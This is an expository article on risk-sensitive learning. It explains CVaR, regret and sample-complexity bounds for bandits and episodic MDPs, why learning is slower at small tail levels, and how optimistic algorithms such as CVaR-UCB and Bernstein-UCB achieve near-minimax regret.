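# Regret and sample complexity when bandits and reinforcement learning optimise CVaR

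## What do CVaR, regret and sample complexity mean?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at tail level α is the average over the worst fraction α of an uncertain quantity's outcomes. At α = 0.1, for example, it is the average over the worst tenth. The measure was developed in finance, where it is also called expected shortfall or tail value-at-risk. It is closely related to the quantile, or value-at-risk, which marks where the worst tenth begins. If the outcomes beyond that point get worse, CVaR falls but the quantile doesn't change.

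Programs that learn by trial and error usually maximise average reward, but an average can hide a rare disaster, so machine learning researchers have also had them optimise CVaR. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (Baudry, Gautron and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an algorithm that recommends planting dates to maize farmers. The date with the highest average yield may be a poor recommendation for a farmer whom one failed harvest would ruin. But a program that optimises for the worst tenth of outcomes has to learn about events it seldom sees, so it learns more slowly. Theorists work out how much more slowly, mostly by proving bounds on two quantities, regret and sample complexity.

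### Bandits, decision processes and returns

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. A learner has A actions, called arms. In each of K rounds it picks one arm and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution, which the learner does not know. It does not see the rewards the other arms would have given. It therefore has to use each choice both to get a good reward and to learn about an arm, and often no single arm is best for both. In the maize example, the arms are planting dates and the reward is the season's yield.

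In a Markov decision process (MDP), the learner's actions also affect which states it faces later. At each step, the learner is in one of S states and picks one of A actions. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, both at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In the episodic version, each episode lasts H steps and begins from the same starting state, and the learner plays K episodes. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) lets the policy depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode, because under CVaR the best next action can depend on the rewards already received.

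The return is the total reward of one episode. It is random even under a fixed policy, because the same actions can lead to different states. Returns here lie between 0 and 1, as in Wang and colleagues' work, which puts short and long episodes on the same scale. A bandit is an MDP with one state and one step, so its return is the reward of a single pull. X can therefore stand for the return of an arm or of a policy, and one definition of CVaR covers both.

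### The worst fraction of outcomes

Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.6, while arm 2 gives 1 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise. Arm 2 has a mean of 0.95, so a learner that maximises the average reward should play it every time. CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average of the worst tenth of an arm's outcomes. For arm 1 this is 0.6. For arm 2, zeros make up 5% of all outcomes and therefore half of the worst tenth. The other half are ones, so its CVaR is 0.5, and arm 1 is the better arm at this tail level.

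The tail has to be filled up with ones because a natural definition of CVaR gives the wrong value for arm 2. The quantile at level α is the smallest return x such that the probability of a return of at most x is at least α. When the return has a continuous distribution, CVaR is the mean of the returns at or below the quantile. For arm 2 at α = 0.1, the quantile is 1, because a return of 0 has probability only 0.05. Every return is at or below 1, so this mean is 0.95, the plain average, which doesn't reflect the risk in the tail. The definition fails because a return exactly equal to the quantile has positive probability. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) assumes this doesn't happen and leaves the general case to a later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. The case is unavoidable in learning theory, because rewards that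 are either 0 or 1 are among its standard test problems.

The formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced for continuous distributions gives the right answer with lumps too. Turned round from losses to returns, it reads:

CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − E[(b − X)⁺] / α }

Here b is a freely chosen threshold. The term (b − X)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below b, or zero if it does not, and E takes the average over all outcomes. Raising b increases the formula's value directly, but each unit of average shortfall reduces it by 1/α units, which is ten units at α = 0.1.

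Raising b by a small step d increases the first term by d. The shortfall also grows by d on every outcome already below b, so the second term grows by d times the probability of being below b, divided by α. Raising b therefore increases the objective only while less than a fraction α of outcomes lie below it, so the best threshold is the α-quantile. In the continuous case, substituting the quantile for b cancels the terms containing it and leaves the average return of the worst fraction α.

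For arm 2 at α = 0.1, the average shortfall is 0.05b when b is between 0 and 1, so the formula gives b − 0.5b = 0.5b, which is largest at b = 1. When b is above 1, outcomes of 1 also fall short, and the formula gives 9.5 − 9b, which decreases as b increases. The maximum is therefore 0.5, which matches the value found by counting.

In this formula, the expression inside the braces is concave in b, so it has no false peaks and a simple search finds the best threshold. The search doesn't require knowing the quantile in advance, because the best threshold is itself the quantile. A learner with n observed returns can estimate CVaR by replacing E with the sample average of the shortfalls. The formula also lets a learner choose the best arm and the best threshold in one joint maximisation. Rockafellar and Uryasev used this approach to choose portfolios, and the algorithms for MDPs use it to choose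 policies.

### From the average to the worst case

The tail level α sets how cautious the objective is. At α = 1, each unit of shortfall has a weight of 1. If b is set to 1, the top of the range, the shortfall is 1 − X and the formula returns the mean of X. As α goes to 0, the weight 1/α grows without limit and heavily penalises any b that the return can fall below. The best b therefore falls towards the lowest return that can occur, and CVaR approaches that worst case.

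The same calculation gives arm 2 a CVaR of 1 − 0.05/α when α is at least 0.05, and 0 when α is smaller.

| Tail level α | Price of shortfall 1/α | CVaR of arm 1 | CVaR of arm 2 | Better arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | arm 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | arm 2 |
| 0.125 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | tie |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 | arm 1 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.6 | 0 | arm 1 |

The ranking of the arms reverses at α = 0.125, though the arms themselves are unchanged. Choosing α therefore means deciding how much weight to give a one-in-twenty failure. Very small values of α can rank arms unreasonably. As α approaches 0, an arm that pays 0 once in a million pulls and 1 otherwise ranks below an arm that always pays 0.01.

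### The same number as a lowest mean

CVaR has a second definition, its dual, which explains part of its appeal where safety matters. Under this definition, CVaR is the lowest mean return obtainable by multiplying each outcome's probability by a factor between 0 and 1/α while keeping the total probability at one. For arm 2 at α = 0.1, the largest allowed factor is 10. Multiplying the probability of the zeros by 10 raises it from 0.05 to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for the ones, so the mean is again 0.5. Arm 1 has only one outcome, so reweighting has no effect. At α = 1, no factor can exceed 1, so the probabilities cannot change and CVaR is the ordinary mean.

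Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, carried this over to decision processes. They imagine an adversary who tampers with the transition probabilities at each step, under the constraint that the tampering factors along any path multiply to at most 1/α. The expected total cost under the worst such tampering equals the CVaR of the total cost. With α = 0.1 the adversary can make one transition ten times as likely, or two successive transitions about 3.2 times as likely each, but cannot do the full tenfold damage at every step. (An adversary with a fresh allowance at each step corresponds to a harsher objective, iterated CVaR; unless stated otherwise, CVaR here is static, which means that it applies once to the return of the whole episode.)

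So a policy with a good CVaR also does well on average when the model of the world is wrong by a limited amount. These errors can only rescale the model's probabilities, so an event with probability zero in the model keeps probability zero, and CVaR offers no protection against a failure that the model leaves out.

### CVaR regret

A learner that doesn't yet know which arm is best will sometimes play a worse one, and CVaR regret measures the total loss. An arm's gap Δ is the best arm's CVaR minus its own, and the regret over K rounds is the sum of the gaps of the arms played. Baudry and colleagues write the expected regret equivalently as the sum, over all arms, of each arm's gap times the expected number of times the learner plays it. For an MDP, Wang and colleagues replace arms with policies, so each episode adds the best achievable CVaR minus the CVaR of the policy played.

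In the example at α = 0.1, arm 2 has a gap of 0.1, so playing it for 1,000 rounds gives a CVaR regret of 100. A learner that plays arm 2 fifty times and then only arm 1 has a regret of 5, however many rounds follow. As with this learner, a good algorithm's regret per round shrinks towards zero, though its total regret may keep growing.

The regret depends on which arm the learner played, not on the reward it received. Over those 1,000 rounds arm 2 yields about 950 in total and arm 1 yields exactly 600, so the learner with the regret of 100 has collected far more reward. If only the total mattered, hardly anyone would choose arm 1, since the total from arm 2 would almost never fall below 600. CVaR per pull suits cases where good outcomes on some pulls do not make up for bad ones on others, for example because each pull affects a different patient or farmer, or because a single zero is a loss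 that later gains cannot repair.

Liang (2021), in *Distributionally-Aware Exploration for CVaR Bandits*, a seminar talk, describes an alternative measure called "proxy regret", which mixes the distributions of all the arms played and then takes the CVaR of the mixture. If a learner alternates between the two arms, the mixture gives 0 with probability 0.025, 0.6 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.475. Its worst tenth is one quarter zeros and three quarters 0.6, an average of 0.45, which is lower than the CVaR of either arm alone. The proxy regret is 0.15 per round, while the CVaR regret is only 0.05. Baudry and colleagues note that the CVaR regret is the smaller of the two, so a guarantee on the proxy regret also holds for the CVaR regret. The regret results that follow concern the CVaR regret, mostly in expectation or with high probability, which is a separate question from how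 badly an unlucky learning run can go.

### Sample complexity

Sometimes only the final choice matters, for instance when learning happens in a simulator. Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan call this pure exploration in *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* and divide it into two versions. In the fixed-budget version, the learner has a set number of pulls and tries to minimise the probability of a wrong choice. In the fixed-confidence version, the learner has a set probability of error and tries to finish quickly. Sample complexity, which applies to the fixed-confidence version, is the number of samples a learner needs to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, an arm or policy whose CVaR is within ε of the best. In the two-arm example at α = 0.1, either arm is acceptable if ε = 0.1, but the learner must tell them apart if ε = 0.05.

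A sample is one pull in a bandit and usually one episode in an MDP. Some results assume a generative model, which is a simulator that lets the learner choose any state and action and draw the next state. A sample is then a single transition.

Low regret is a stronger requirement than finding one good policy, because it also limits losses during learning. Wang and colleagues call finding one good policy the easier task, and remark that a uniform mixture of the policies played by a low-regret algorithm is a good policy. For CVaR, this depends on how often a policy is drawn from the mixture. If the learner draws one of the K policies at random and keeps it, its gap is on average the total regret divided by K. If the learner draws again before every episode, the return follows the blended distribution, which can have a lower CVaR than every policy in the mixture, as in the alternating learner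 example.

### Conventions for the tail level

Papers differ on whether X is a return or a loss, and on whether α is the probability of the tail or of everything outside it. *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits* (2020) and *Index-Based Policy for Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit* (2018), for example, both average the upper tail, with a larger α meaning more caution.

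| Source | Outcome | Tail level α as used here |
|---|---|---|
| Baudry and colleagues; Liang | reward | their α |
| Wang and colleagues | return | their τ |
| Chow and colleagues | cost | their α |
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | loss | 1 minus their β |
| Tan and colleagues | loss | 1 minus their α |
| *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits* | loss | 1 minus its α |
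| *Index-Based Policy for Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit* | upper tail | 1 minus its α |

A return is a loss with its sign changed. Switching from losses to returns also changes the sign of the CVaR, moves the worst outcomes from the upper tail to the lower one, and turns the minimum over thresholds in the loss formula into the maximum used here. A "95% CVaR" of losses is therefore minus the CVaR of returns at α = 0.05. Rockafellar and Uryasev write α for the threshold, which is b here. Baudry and colleagues write K for the number of arms, which is A here, and T for the number of rounds, which is K here.

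## Why does learning need more data as the tail level shrinks?

At α = 0.01, a sample of 1,000 returns contains about ten from the worst hundredth of the distribution. About αn of n returns fall in the tail, and an estimate of CVaR depends mostly on those few. The usual estimate is the empirical CVaR, which is the CVaR of the sample itself. When αn is a whole number, it equals the average of the αn lowest returns. With n = 100 and α = 0.01, that is the single lowest return, and there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power 100) that the sample contains nothing from the worst hundredth, in which case the estimate is too high.

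A single return can also change the empirical CVaR more than the mean. Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, shows that replacing one of n returns between 0 and 1 can change the empirical CVaR by as much as 1/(αn), compared with 1/n for the mean.

Arm 2 from the earlier example, which pays 0 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, shows the effect. At α = 0.1, its empirical CVaR is one minus ten times the fraction of zeros in the sample. A thousand pulls give about 50 zeros, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the CVaR estimate is about 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The estimate of the arm's mean from the same pulls has a standard deviation of only about 0.007. The CVaR error is ten times larger because the estimate divides the sampling error by α. A crude bound on the sampling error before this division gives a CVaR error of order 1/(α√n), and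 a more careful one gives 1/√(αn).

### A band around the whole distribution

The crude bound starts from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Let F(x) be the probability of a return of at most x, and let F̂(x) be the fraction of the n observed returns that are at most x. With probability at least 1 − δ, F̂(x) lies within

η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of F(x) for every x at once. This holds for any distribution, including one with lumps.

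For returns between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall E[(b − X)⁺] is the area under F between 0 and b. If F̂ is within η of F everywhere, the areas under them differ by at most η. The CVaR formula divides the shortfall by α, so the true and empirical objectives differ by at most η/α at every threshold b, and their maxima also differ by at most η/α. The error of the empirical CVaR is therefore of order 1/(α√n).

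With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, η is about 0.0136. At α = 0.01 the bound on the CVaR error is then 1.36, which is useless because the CVaR lies between 0 and 1. The bound is this loose because the band has the same width at every x, although the uncertainty in F̂(x) varies with x. Where F(x) = 0.01, the standard deviation of F̂(x) is only about 0.001.

One advantage of the band is that it still works when the samples come from a slightly wrong distribution. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) treats the case where the distribution function of the sampled variable is within γ of the right one everywhere. The band then widens to η + γ and the error bound becomes (η + γ)/α. At α = 0.01, a discrepancy of γ = 0.01 makes the bound useless however many samples there are. This is reasonable, since the 1% of the distribution that the samples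 misrepresent may contain all the bad outcomes.

### Shortfalls below the quantile are rare

The better bound uses the shortfall below a single threshold, the true α-quantile q. A return X lies strictly below q with probability at most α, so the shortfall (q − X)⁺ is nonzero with probability at most α. It never exceeds 1, so its variance is at most α. The average of n such shortfalls has a standard deviation of at most √(α/n), and dividing by α gives 1/√(αn).

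Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound for averages of variables with small variance, makes this precise. With L = ln(1/δ), the average shortfall in the sample exceeds its expected value by more than √(2αL/n) + L/(3n) with probability at most δ. The empirical CVaR is a maximum over thresholds, so it is at least as large as the empirical objective at q. Hence, except with probability δ,

empirical CVaR ≥ CVaR − √(2L/(αn)) − L/(3αn).

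It is harder to show that the estimate is not much too high, because the best threshold for the sample may differ from q. The dual definition, with its weights between 0 and 1/α that average to one, helps here. For the true distribution, the weights that give the lowest mean are 1/α below q, 0 above q, and a value in between at q itself if q has positive probability.

We can apply the same weights to the sample. They never exceed 1/α and their expected value is 1, so their variance is at most 1/α and their sample average is within roughly 1/√(αn) of 1. By the same reasoning, the weighted mean of the sampled returns is within roughly 1/√(αn) of the true CVaR. If the weights average slightly more than 1, reducing them to average 1 only lowers the weighted mean. If they average slightly less, increasing them raises it by at most the missing amount, because no return exceeds 1. The adjusted weights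 are allowed for the sample, and the empirical CVaR is the lowest mean over all allowed weights, so it cannot exceed the mean under the adjusted weights. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) builds its proof on weights that are approximately normalised in this way.

Combining the two directions gives an error of at most 2√(2L/(αn)) + 2L/(3αn) with probability at least 1 − δ, where L is now ln(3/δ). For n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.18 at α = 0.01, compared with 0.43 from the band. At α = 0.001 it is 0.60, while the band gives a useless 4.3. The band has smaller constants, though, so it gives the smaller bound when α is above roughly 0.06.

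Both are worst-case bounds, and some distributions need much less data. If returns are uniform between 0 and 1, the worst fraction α of them lie between 0 and α, so they hardly differ from one another when α is small. The standard deviation of the empirical CVaR is then about √(α/(3n)), which shrinks with α. Smaller tail levels need more data when the tail contains rare returns far below the rest.

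### Brown's bounds and later refinements

Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, gave the first bounds of this kind. His bound on optimistic errors, where the estimate makes an arm look better than it is, scales as 1/√(αn), but it requires a continuous distribution and so does not apply to rewards of 0 or 1. His bound on pessimistic errors is more general, but Mhammedi and colleagues note that its dependence on α is worse than necessary and credit a 2010 paper by Wang and Gao with correcting this.

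Thomas and Learned-Miller published bounds in 2019 that do not require continuity. When stated for returns, their guarantee that an arm's CVaR is not too low requires a limit on how bad a return can be, but not on how good. But Thomas confirms in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (2020) that the width of their interval scales with 1/α, while Brown's scales with 1/√α, so neither is always better.

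*Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019), by Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan, gives two-sided bounds of order 1/√(αn) for bounded variables. Wang and colleagues note that its proof, like Wang and Gao's, appears to need a continuous distribution, though neither paper states this condition, and themselves prove a two-sided bound of the same order for every distribution on a bounded range.

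Mhammedi and colleagues also get a smaller error bound for arms with mild tails. Their losses lie between 0 and 1 and can be read as one minus the return. Their bound on how far the true tail loss exceeds its estimate is of order √(C/(αn)), where C is the estimated CVaR of the loss. If an arm's worst returns average 0.96, C is 0.04 and the leading term is a fifth of what it would be at C = 1.

### Two arms that are hard to tell apart

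No estimator can improve on 1/√(αn) for all bounded distributions. The proof compares two arms that pay either 0 or 1. The first pays 1 with probability 1 − α. Its worst fraction α of outcomes is all zeros, so its CVaR is 0. The second pays 1 with probability 1 − α + ε, where ε is a small shift in probability (not the accuracy in the definition of sample complexity). Zeros make up only α − ε of its tail and ones make up the rest, so its CVaR is ε/α. The gap between the arms is Δ = ε/α, which is 100ε at α = 0.01.

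The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence one pull provides about which arm it came from. It is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two arms give to the observed reward. Here it equals

α ln( α/(α − ε) ) + (1 − α) ln( (1 − α)/(1 − α + ε) ).

For α below 1/2, replacing 1 − α by α in the second term can only increase the sum. The result simplifies to −α ln(1 − ε²/α²), which is at most 2ε²/α, or 2αΔ², provided Δ is no more than about 0.89. The inequality fails when ε is close to α, although Wang and colleagues state it for every ε up to α. At ε = α the second arm never pays 0, so a single 0 rules it out and the divergence is infinite.

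Evidence from independent pulls adds up, so n pulls have a divergence of at most 2nαΔ². The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then limits any test that tries to name the arm. The probability of taking the first arm for the second, plus the probability of the opposite mistake, is at least ½·exp(−2nαΔ²). If both probabilities are to be at most δ, the test needs

n ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / (2αΔ²),

which for δ = 0.05 is about 0.8/(αΔ²).

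The same rule follows from counting zeros. After n = 1/(αΔ²) pulls, the expected numbers of zeros from the two arms differ by nε = 1/Δ, and the standard deviation of each count is about √(nα) = 1/Δ, so the expected counts are about one standard deviation apart. The table gives this number of pulls for a gap of 0.1, next to the number the DKW bound implies.

| Tail level α | Chance of a zero, first and second arm | Pulls: 1/(αΔ²) | Pulls by the DKW bound: 1/(α²Δ²) |
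|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% and 9% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1% and 0.9% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% and 0.09% | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |

In each row, the number of pulls in the third column yields about 100 zeros from the first arm and 90 from the second. The number of tail outcomes needed depends only on the gap, but they take longer to collect when α is smaller. Telling the arms apart with a 5% chance of error each way takes about ten times as many pulls as the third column shows, in every row. The last column reflects the method of proof and overstates how many samples the problem requires. At α = 0.001, a learner that sized its samples by the band would use a thousand times more than the order of magnitude required.

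The variance bound shows that a number of samples proportional to 1/(αΔ²) is also enough, so the rule is settled up to constants and logarithms. The number of samples needed doubles when α is halved and quadruples when the gap Δ is halved. Mansouri's analysis of estimators that must protect the privacy of each record gives the same unavoidable error, 1/√(αn), before counting the error that privacy protection adds. The rule also applies to testing a finished agent, because repeated episodes of a fixed policy are independent draws from one distribution.

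### From detecting a gap to regret

A bandit learner has to divide its K pulls among A arms. If each arm gets around K/A pulls, the learner cannot detect gaps much smaller than √(A/(αK)). Playing an arm with such a gap for a constant share of the K rounds costs about √(AK/α). Wang and colleagues make this into a theorem. For any α below 1/2 and any algorithm, there is a bandit with rewards of 0 and 1, and a large enough K, for which

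expected regret ≥ √( (A − 1)K/α ) / (24e),

where 24e is about 65.

Their proof uses two problems. In the first, arm 1 pays 1 with probability 1 − α + ε, and every other arm pays 1 with probability 1 − α. The algorithm pulls at least one of those other arms at most K/(A − 1) times on average. The second problem is identical except that this arm pays 1 with probability 1 − α + 2ε.

In the first problem every pull of an arm other than arm 1 costs ε/α. In the second, every pull of arm 1 costs ε/α. An algorithm with low regret in both would have to play arm 1 in more than half of the rounds of the first problem and in fewer than half of the rounds of the second. But the only evidence about which problem it faces comes from the neglected arm. Each pull of that arm has a divergence of at most 8ε²/α, because the shift is now 2ε. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the regrets in the two problems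 add up to at least

(Kε/(4α)) · exp( −8Kε²/((A − 1)α) ).

Choosing ε² = (A − 1)α/(8K) makes the exponent −1, and the larger of the two regrets is at least half their sum. Together, these give the theorem with 22.6e, which is rounded up to 24e in its statement.

The argument works only if the shift 2ε stays below α, so K must be at least of order (A − 1)/α; K ≥ (A − 1)/α is enough. The printed theorem requires only K ≥ √((A − 1)/(8α)), which appears to be a mistake. With two arms and α equal to one in ten million, that condition would allow K = 1,119. The theorem would then imply a regret of about 1,621, but each pull can add at most 1 to the regret, so the total cannot exceed 1,119. In runs shorter than (A − 1)/α, the expected number of tail outcomes per arm is less than about one. The same two problems with a fixed gap then show that the learner's worst-case regret grows in proportion to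 K.

For 11 arms and 100,000 rounds, the theorem gives a regret of at least 48 at α = 0.1 and at least 485 at α = 0.001. Both are small compared with 100,000, and the constant 24e is probably far from the best possible. The useful part is that the bound exceeds the usual √(AK) for average reward by a factor of 1/√α. Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that attains the rate up to logarithmic factors, and they extend the lower bound to MDPs.

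The hard problem in the theorem depends on the algorithm and on K, and its gap of √((A − 1)/(8αK)) shrinks as K grows. At K = 100,000 in the example, the gap is 0.011 for α = 0.1 and 0.11 for α = 0.001. Because the hard problem changes with K, the theorem doesn't imply that regret keeps growing like √K on a bandit with fixed gaps.

### Heavy-tailed returns

All of this assumes returns between 0 and 1. If returns can be arbitrarily low, the shortfall below the quantile can be huge, and its variance can exceed α. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) covers unbounded outcomes whose extremes are about as rare as those of a normal or exponential distribution, and *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) covers heavier tails.

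Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, point out that both of these works assume a strictly increasing distribution function, which excludes rewards of 0 or 1. They drop that assumption in their own error bounds and require only that the loss, raised to the power 1 + λ, has a mean of at most M, for some λ between 0 and 1. Up to constants and logarithms the error is then

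(1/α) · M^(1/(1+λ)) · n^(−λ/(1+λ)),

and they state a lower bound of the same order for choosing among many candidates.

A small example shows where this rate comes from. Suppose one arm never has a loss, and another has a loss of (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)) with probability 1/n, which just meets the condition. About 37% of the time, n pulls of the second arm produce no loss, so the data look the same for both arms. But if 1/n is below α, their CVaRs differ by the full expression above.

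With M = 1, α = 0.01 and a gap of 0.1, the rate implies about a million samples at λ = 1, where the losses have finite variance, and about a billion at λ = 1/2. Bounded returns needed about 10,000. At λ = 1 the number of samples grows as 1/(α²Δ²), so the last column of the table gives the right order here, though it is far too pessimistic for bounded returns. Mulumudi and colleagues also show that a single observation can change which candidate looks best, even when the true best is clearly ahead. The probability of this falls only as a power of n.

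A median of means limits the influence of extreme observations. It splits the sample into blocks, computes an estimate from each and takes the median, so a few bad blocks have little effect. *Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means* (2026) applies this to CVaR for heavy-tailed data that are dependent over time, such as financial returns (the α in its title measures dependence, not the tail level). Its guarantees hold even if an adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which blocks to corrupt. When the dependence fades geometrically, the probability of an error above any fixed size falls faster than any inverse power of the sample size. The method protects against misleading observations, but it can't make up for a rare loss missing from the sample.

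## How small can worst-case regret be in a CVaR bandit?

No algorithm can guarantee regret far below √(AK/α) on every bandit with returns between 0 and 1. Algorithms that are optimistic about arms they have rarely tried come within logarithmic factors of this rate. The hard part of designing one is deciding how optimistic to make it.

### Optimism under uncertainty

An optimistic learner gives each arm an index, the highest CVaR the arm could plausibly have given its rewards so far, and plays the arm with the highest index. An arm with few pulls has a wide range of plausible values, so its index is high and the learner tries it. Either the arm turns out to be good, or the new rewards bring its index down. The names of these algorithms usually include UCB, for upper confidence bound.

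Suppose that the best arm's index is at least its true CVaR. The learner plays the arm with the highest index, so the regret in that round is at most the played arm's index minus that arm's true CVaR. If this excess is at most c/√n after n pulls of the arm, then N pulls add at most c(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N) < 2c√N to the regret. Over K rounds and A arms, the total is at most 2c√(AK). An index with c of order 1/α therefore gives a regret bound of order √(AK)/α, and one with c of order 1/√α gives the minimax rate √(AK/α). At α = 0.01, the two rates differ by a factor of ten.

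Galichet and colleagues proposed an early algorithm of this family, MARAB, in 2013. According to Chang, Zhu and Tan (2020), in *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits*, it aimed to pull risky arms as rarely as possible. In 2018, Cassel and colleagues proposed U-UCB as part of a framework that covers many risk measures besides CVaR. Both algorithms combine an arm's empirical CVaR with a confidence term, but Baudry and colleagues consider U-UCB's guarantees stronger than MARAB's.

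### CVaR-UCB moves the worst rewards to the top

Tamkin, Keramati and colleagues proposed CVaR-UCB in 2019, in the workshop paper that Liang's talk presents. Instead of adding a bonus to the estimated CVaR, it makes the whole estimated distribution optimistic. If F̂ is the empirical distribution function of an arm after n pulls, the optimistic version for x below 1 is

F̃(x) = max( F̂(x) − η, 0 ), with η = √( ln(2K²) / (2n) ),

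and the index is the CVaR of F̃. The width η comes from the DKW band with δ = 1/K². Lowering the distribution function by η amounts to taking a fraction η of the sample, starting with the lowest rewards, and replacing them with rewards of 1. U-UCB, in contrast, raises every reward by the same amount, which depends only on the number of pulls.

The difference is large for an arm whose reward is always 0.6. If η is below 0.99, moving a fraction η of its rewards up to 1 leaves the worst hundredth of the sample at 0.6, so at α = 0.01 the CVaR-UCB index equals the true CVaR. A bonus that ignores the shape of the distribution would still add η/α, or 100η.

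The regret proof counts pulls. Both F̂ and the true distribution function lie within the band, so the index exceeds the true CVaR by at most 2η/α. An arm with gap Δ can keep the highest index only while 2η/α is at least Δ, which means for about 4 ln(√2·K)/(α²Δ²) pulls. Arms with a gap below some value Δ₀ cost at most KΔ₀ in total, and the other arms cost about 4A ln(√2·K)/(α²Δ₀). Choosing Δ₀ to balance these amounts gives

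expected regret ≤ (4/α)·√( AK ln(√2·K) ) + 3A.

The proof assumes that rewards lie in a known range but not that their distribution is continuous. At α = 1 the leading term is the same as in the usual UCB bound for average reward. For smaller α the bound exceeds the minimax rate by a factor of 1/√α, as do the bounds for other algorithms from the same period. Chang and colleagues tabulate four confidence-bound algorithms, and for each the bound on pulls of a worse arm grows as ln K/(α²Δ²).

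The factor 1/α reflects how the algorithm actually behaves, not just a loose step in the proof. For example, suppose α = 0.01 and there are a million rounds. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.9, while arm 2 gives 0 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise, so its CVaR is 0. The index of arm 2 stays above 0.9 until η falls to 0.009, which takes about 175,000 pulls. Each pull adds 0.9 to the regret, for a total of about 157,000. If arm 1 gives a smaller constant reward, chosen to suit K, the same construction gives a regret of order √K/α in longer runs.

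### Brown-UCB and the missing term

Tamkin and colleagues also tested an algorithm that adds a bonus directly to the estimate. Brown-UCB, named after Brown's error bound of order 1/√(αn), has the index

empirical CVaR + √( 5 ln(3/δ) / (αn) ).

This is the same as subtracting √(5α ln(3/δ)/n) from the average shortfall at every threshold. The regret is of order √(AK/α) up to logarithmic factors, but the proof assumes that rewards have a continuous distribution. Wang and colleagues point out that without this assumption the bonus may not be optimistic.

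The lower bound on the shortfall can fail after a single pull. Let α = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, and let an arm pay 0 with probability 0.009 and 1 otherwise. The best threshold is 1, and the true expected shortfall below it is 0.009. If the first pull pays 0, the average shortfall in the sample is 1. Subtracting the bonus, √(0.05 × ln 3000) ≈ 0.63, gives a supposed lower bound of 0.37, about forty times the true value. This happens with probability 0.009, nine times the allowed failure rate.

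The square-root term describes fluctuations in a sample that contains many tail outcomes. When n is small compared with 1/α, the sample usually contains none, but a single zero raises the average shortfall by 1/n regardless of α. Bernstein's inequality has a second term, of order ln(1/δ)/n, to account for such isolated events. In the example, this term alone is 6.9, which pushes the lower bound on the shortfall below 0 and makes it valid again.

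Baudry and colleagues found a separate flaw in Brown-UCB. Its derivation takes an inequality for losses and applies it to rewards, so it bounds the wrong error. An optimistic algorithm needs a bound on how far an arm's estimated CVaR can fall below its true CVaR. Brown's bound in that direction is of order 1/(α√n), and an algorithm with this larger bonus is the same as U-UCB.

Both objections apply to the published proof and its shortfall estimates, but neither makes the original index too low when returns lie between 0 and 1. After the unlucky first pull, the index is 0.63/0.01 = 63, although no CVaR can exceed 1. Bernstein's inequality gives the one-sided bound that optimism requires, and Brown-UCB's bonus covers both of its terms whenever αn is at least about a sixth of ln(3/δ). When αn is smaller, the bonus is above 5, so the index is higher than any possible CVaR. The index is therefore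 optimistic for discrete rewards too, with the intended probability. Wang and colleagues' two-sided error bound for the empirical CVaR then extends the rate √(AK/α) to Brown-UCB without the continuity assumption.

### Bernstein-UCB and its proof

Wang and colleagues built the second term into their algorithm from the start. Bernstein-UCB computes, for every arm and threshold b, the average shortfall of the observed rewards below b, and subtracts the bonus

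B = √(2αL/n) + L/n, with L = ln(AK/δ).

The index is the maximum over b of b − (average shortfall − B)/α. Since B does not depend on b, this equals the empirical CVaR plus √(2L/(αn)) + L/(αn). The theorem holds for any rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

CVaR regret ≤ 4√(AK/α)·L + 16AL²/α.

The learner chooses arms based on earlier rewards, so the number of samples from each arm is random. To handle this, Wang and colleagues first imagine a table with K cells for each arm, filled with independent rewards before the first round. Each pull of an arm reveals its next cell. For every fixed n, the first n cells of an arm are an independent sample, and a union bound over the AK pairs of arm and n replaces ln(1/δ) with L.

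As in the error bound for the empirical CVaR, Bernstein's inequality applies to the shortfall below the best arm's true α-quantile. With high probability, the average shortfall minus B is at most the true mean shortfall, so the best arm's index is optimistic, meaning it is at least the arm's CVaR.

It remains to bound how far the played arm's index exceeds its true CVaR. This excess consists of the bonus, which is √(2L/(αn)) + L/(αn), and the error of the empirical CVaR, which is at most √(3L/(αn)) + 15L/(αn) once n ≥ 25L. Together they are at most

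√(10L/(αn)) + 16L/(αn).

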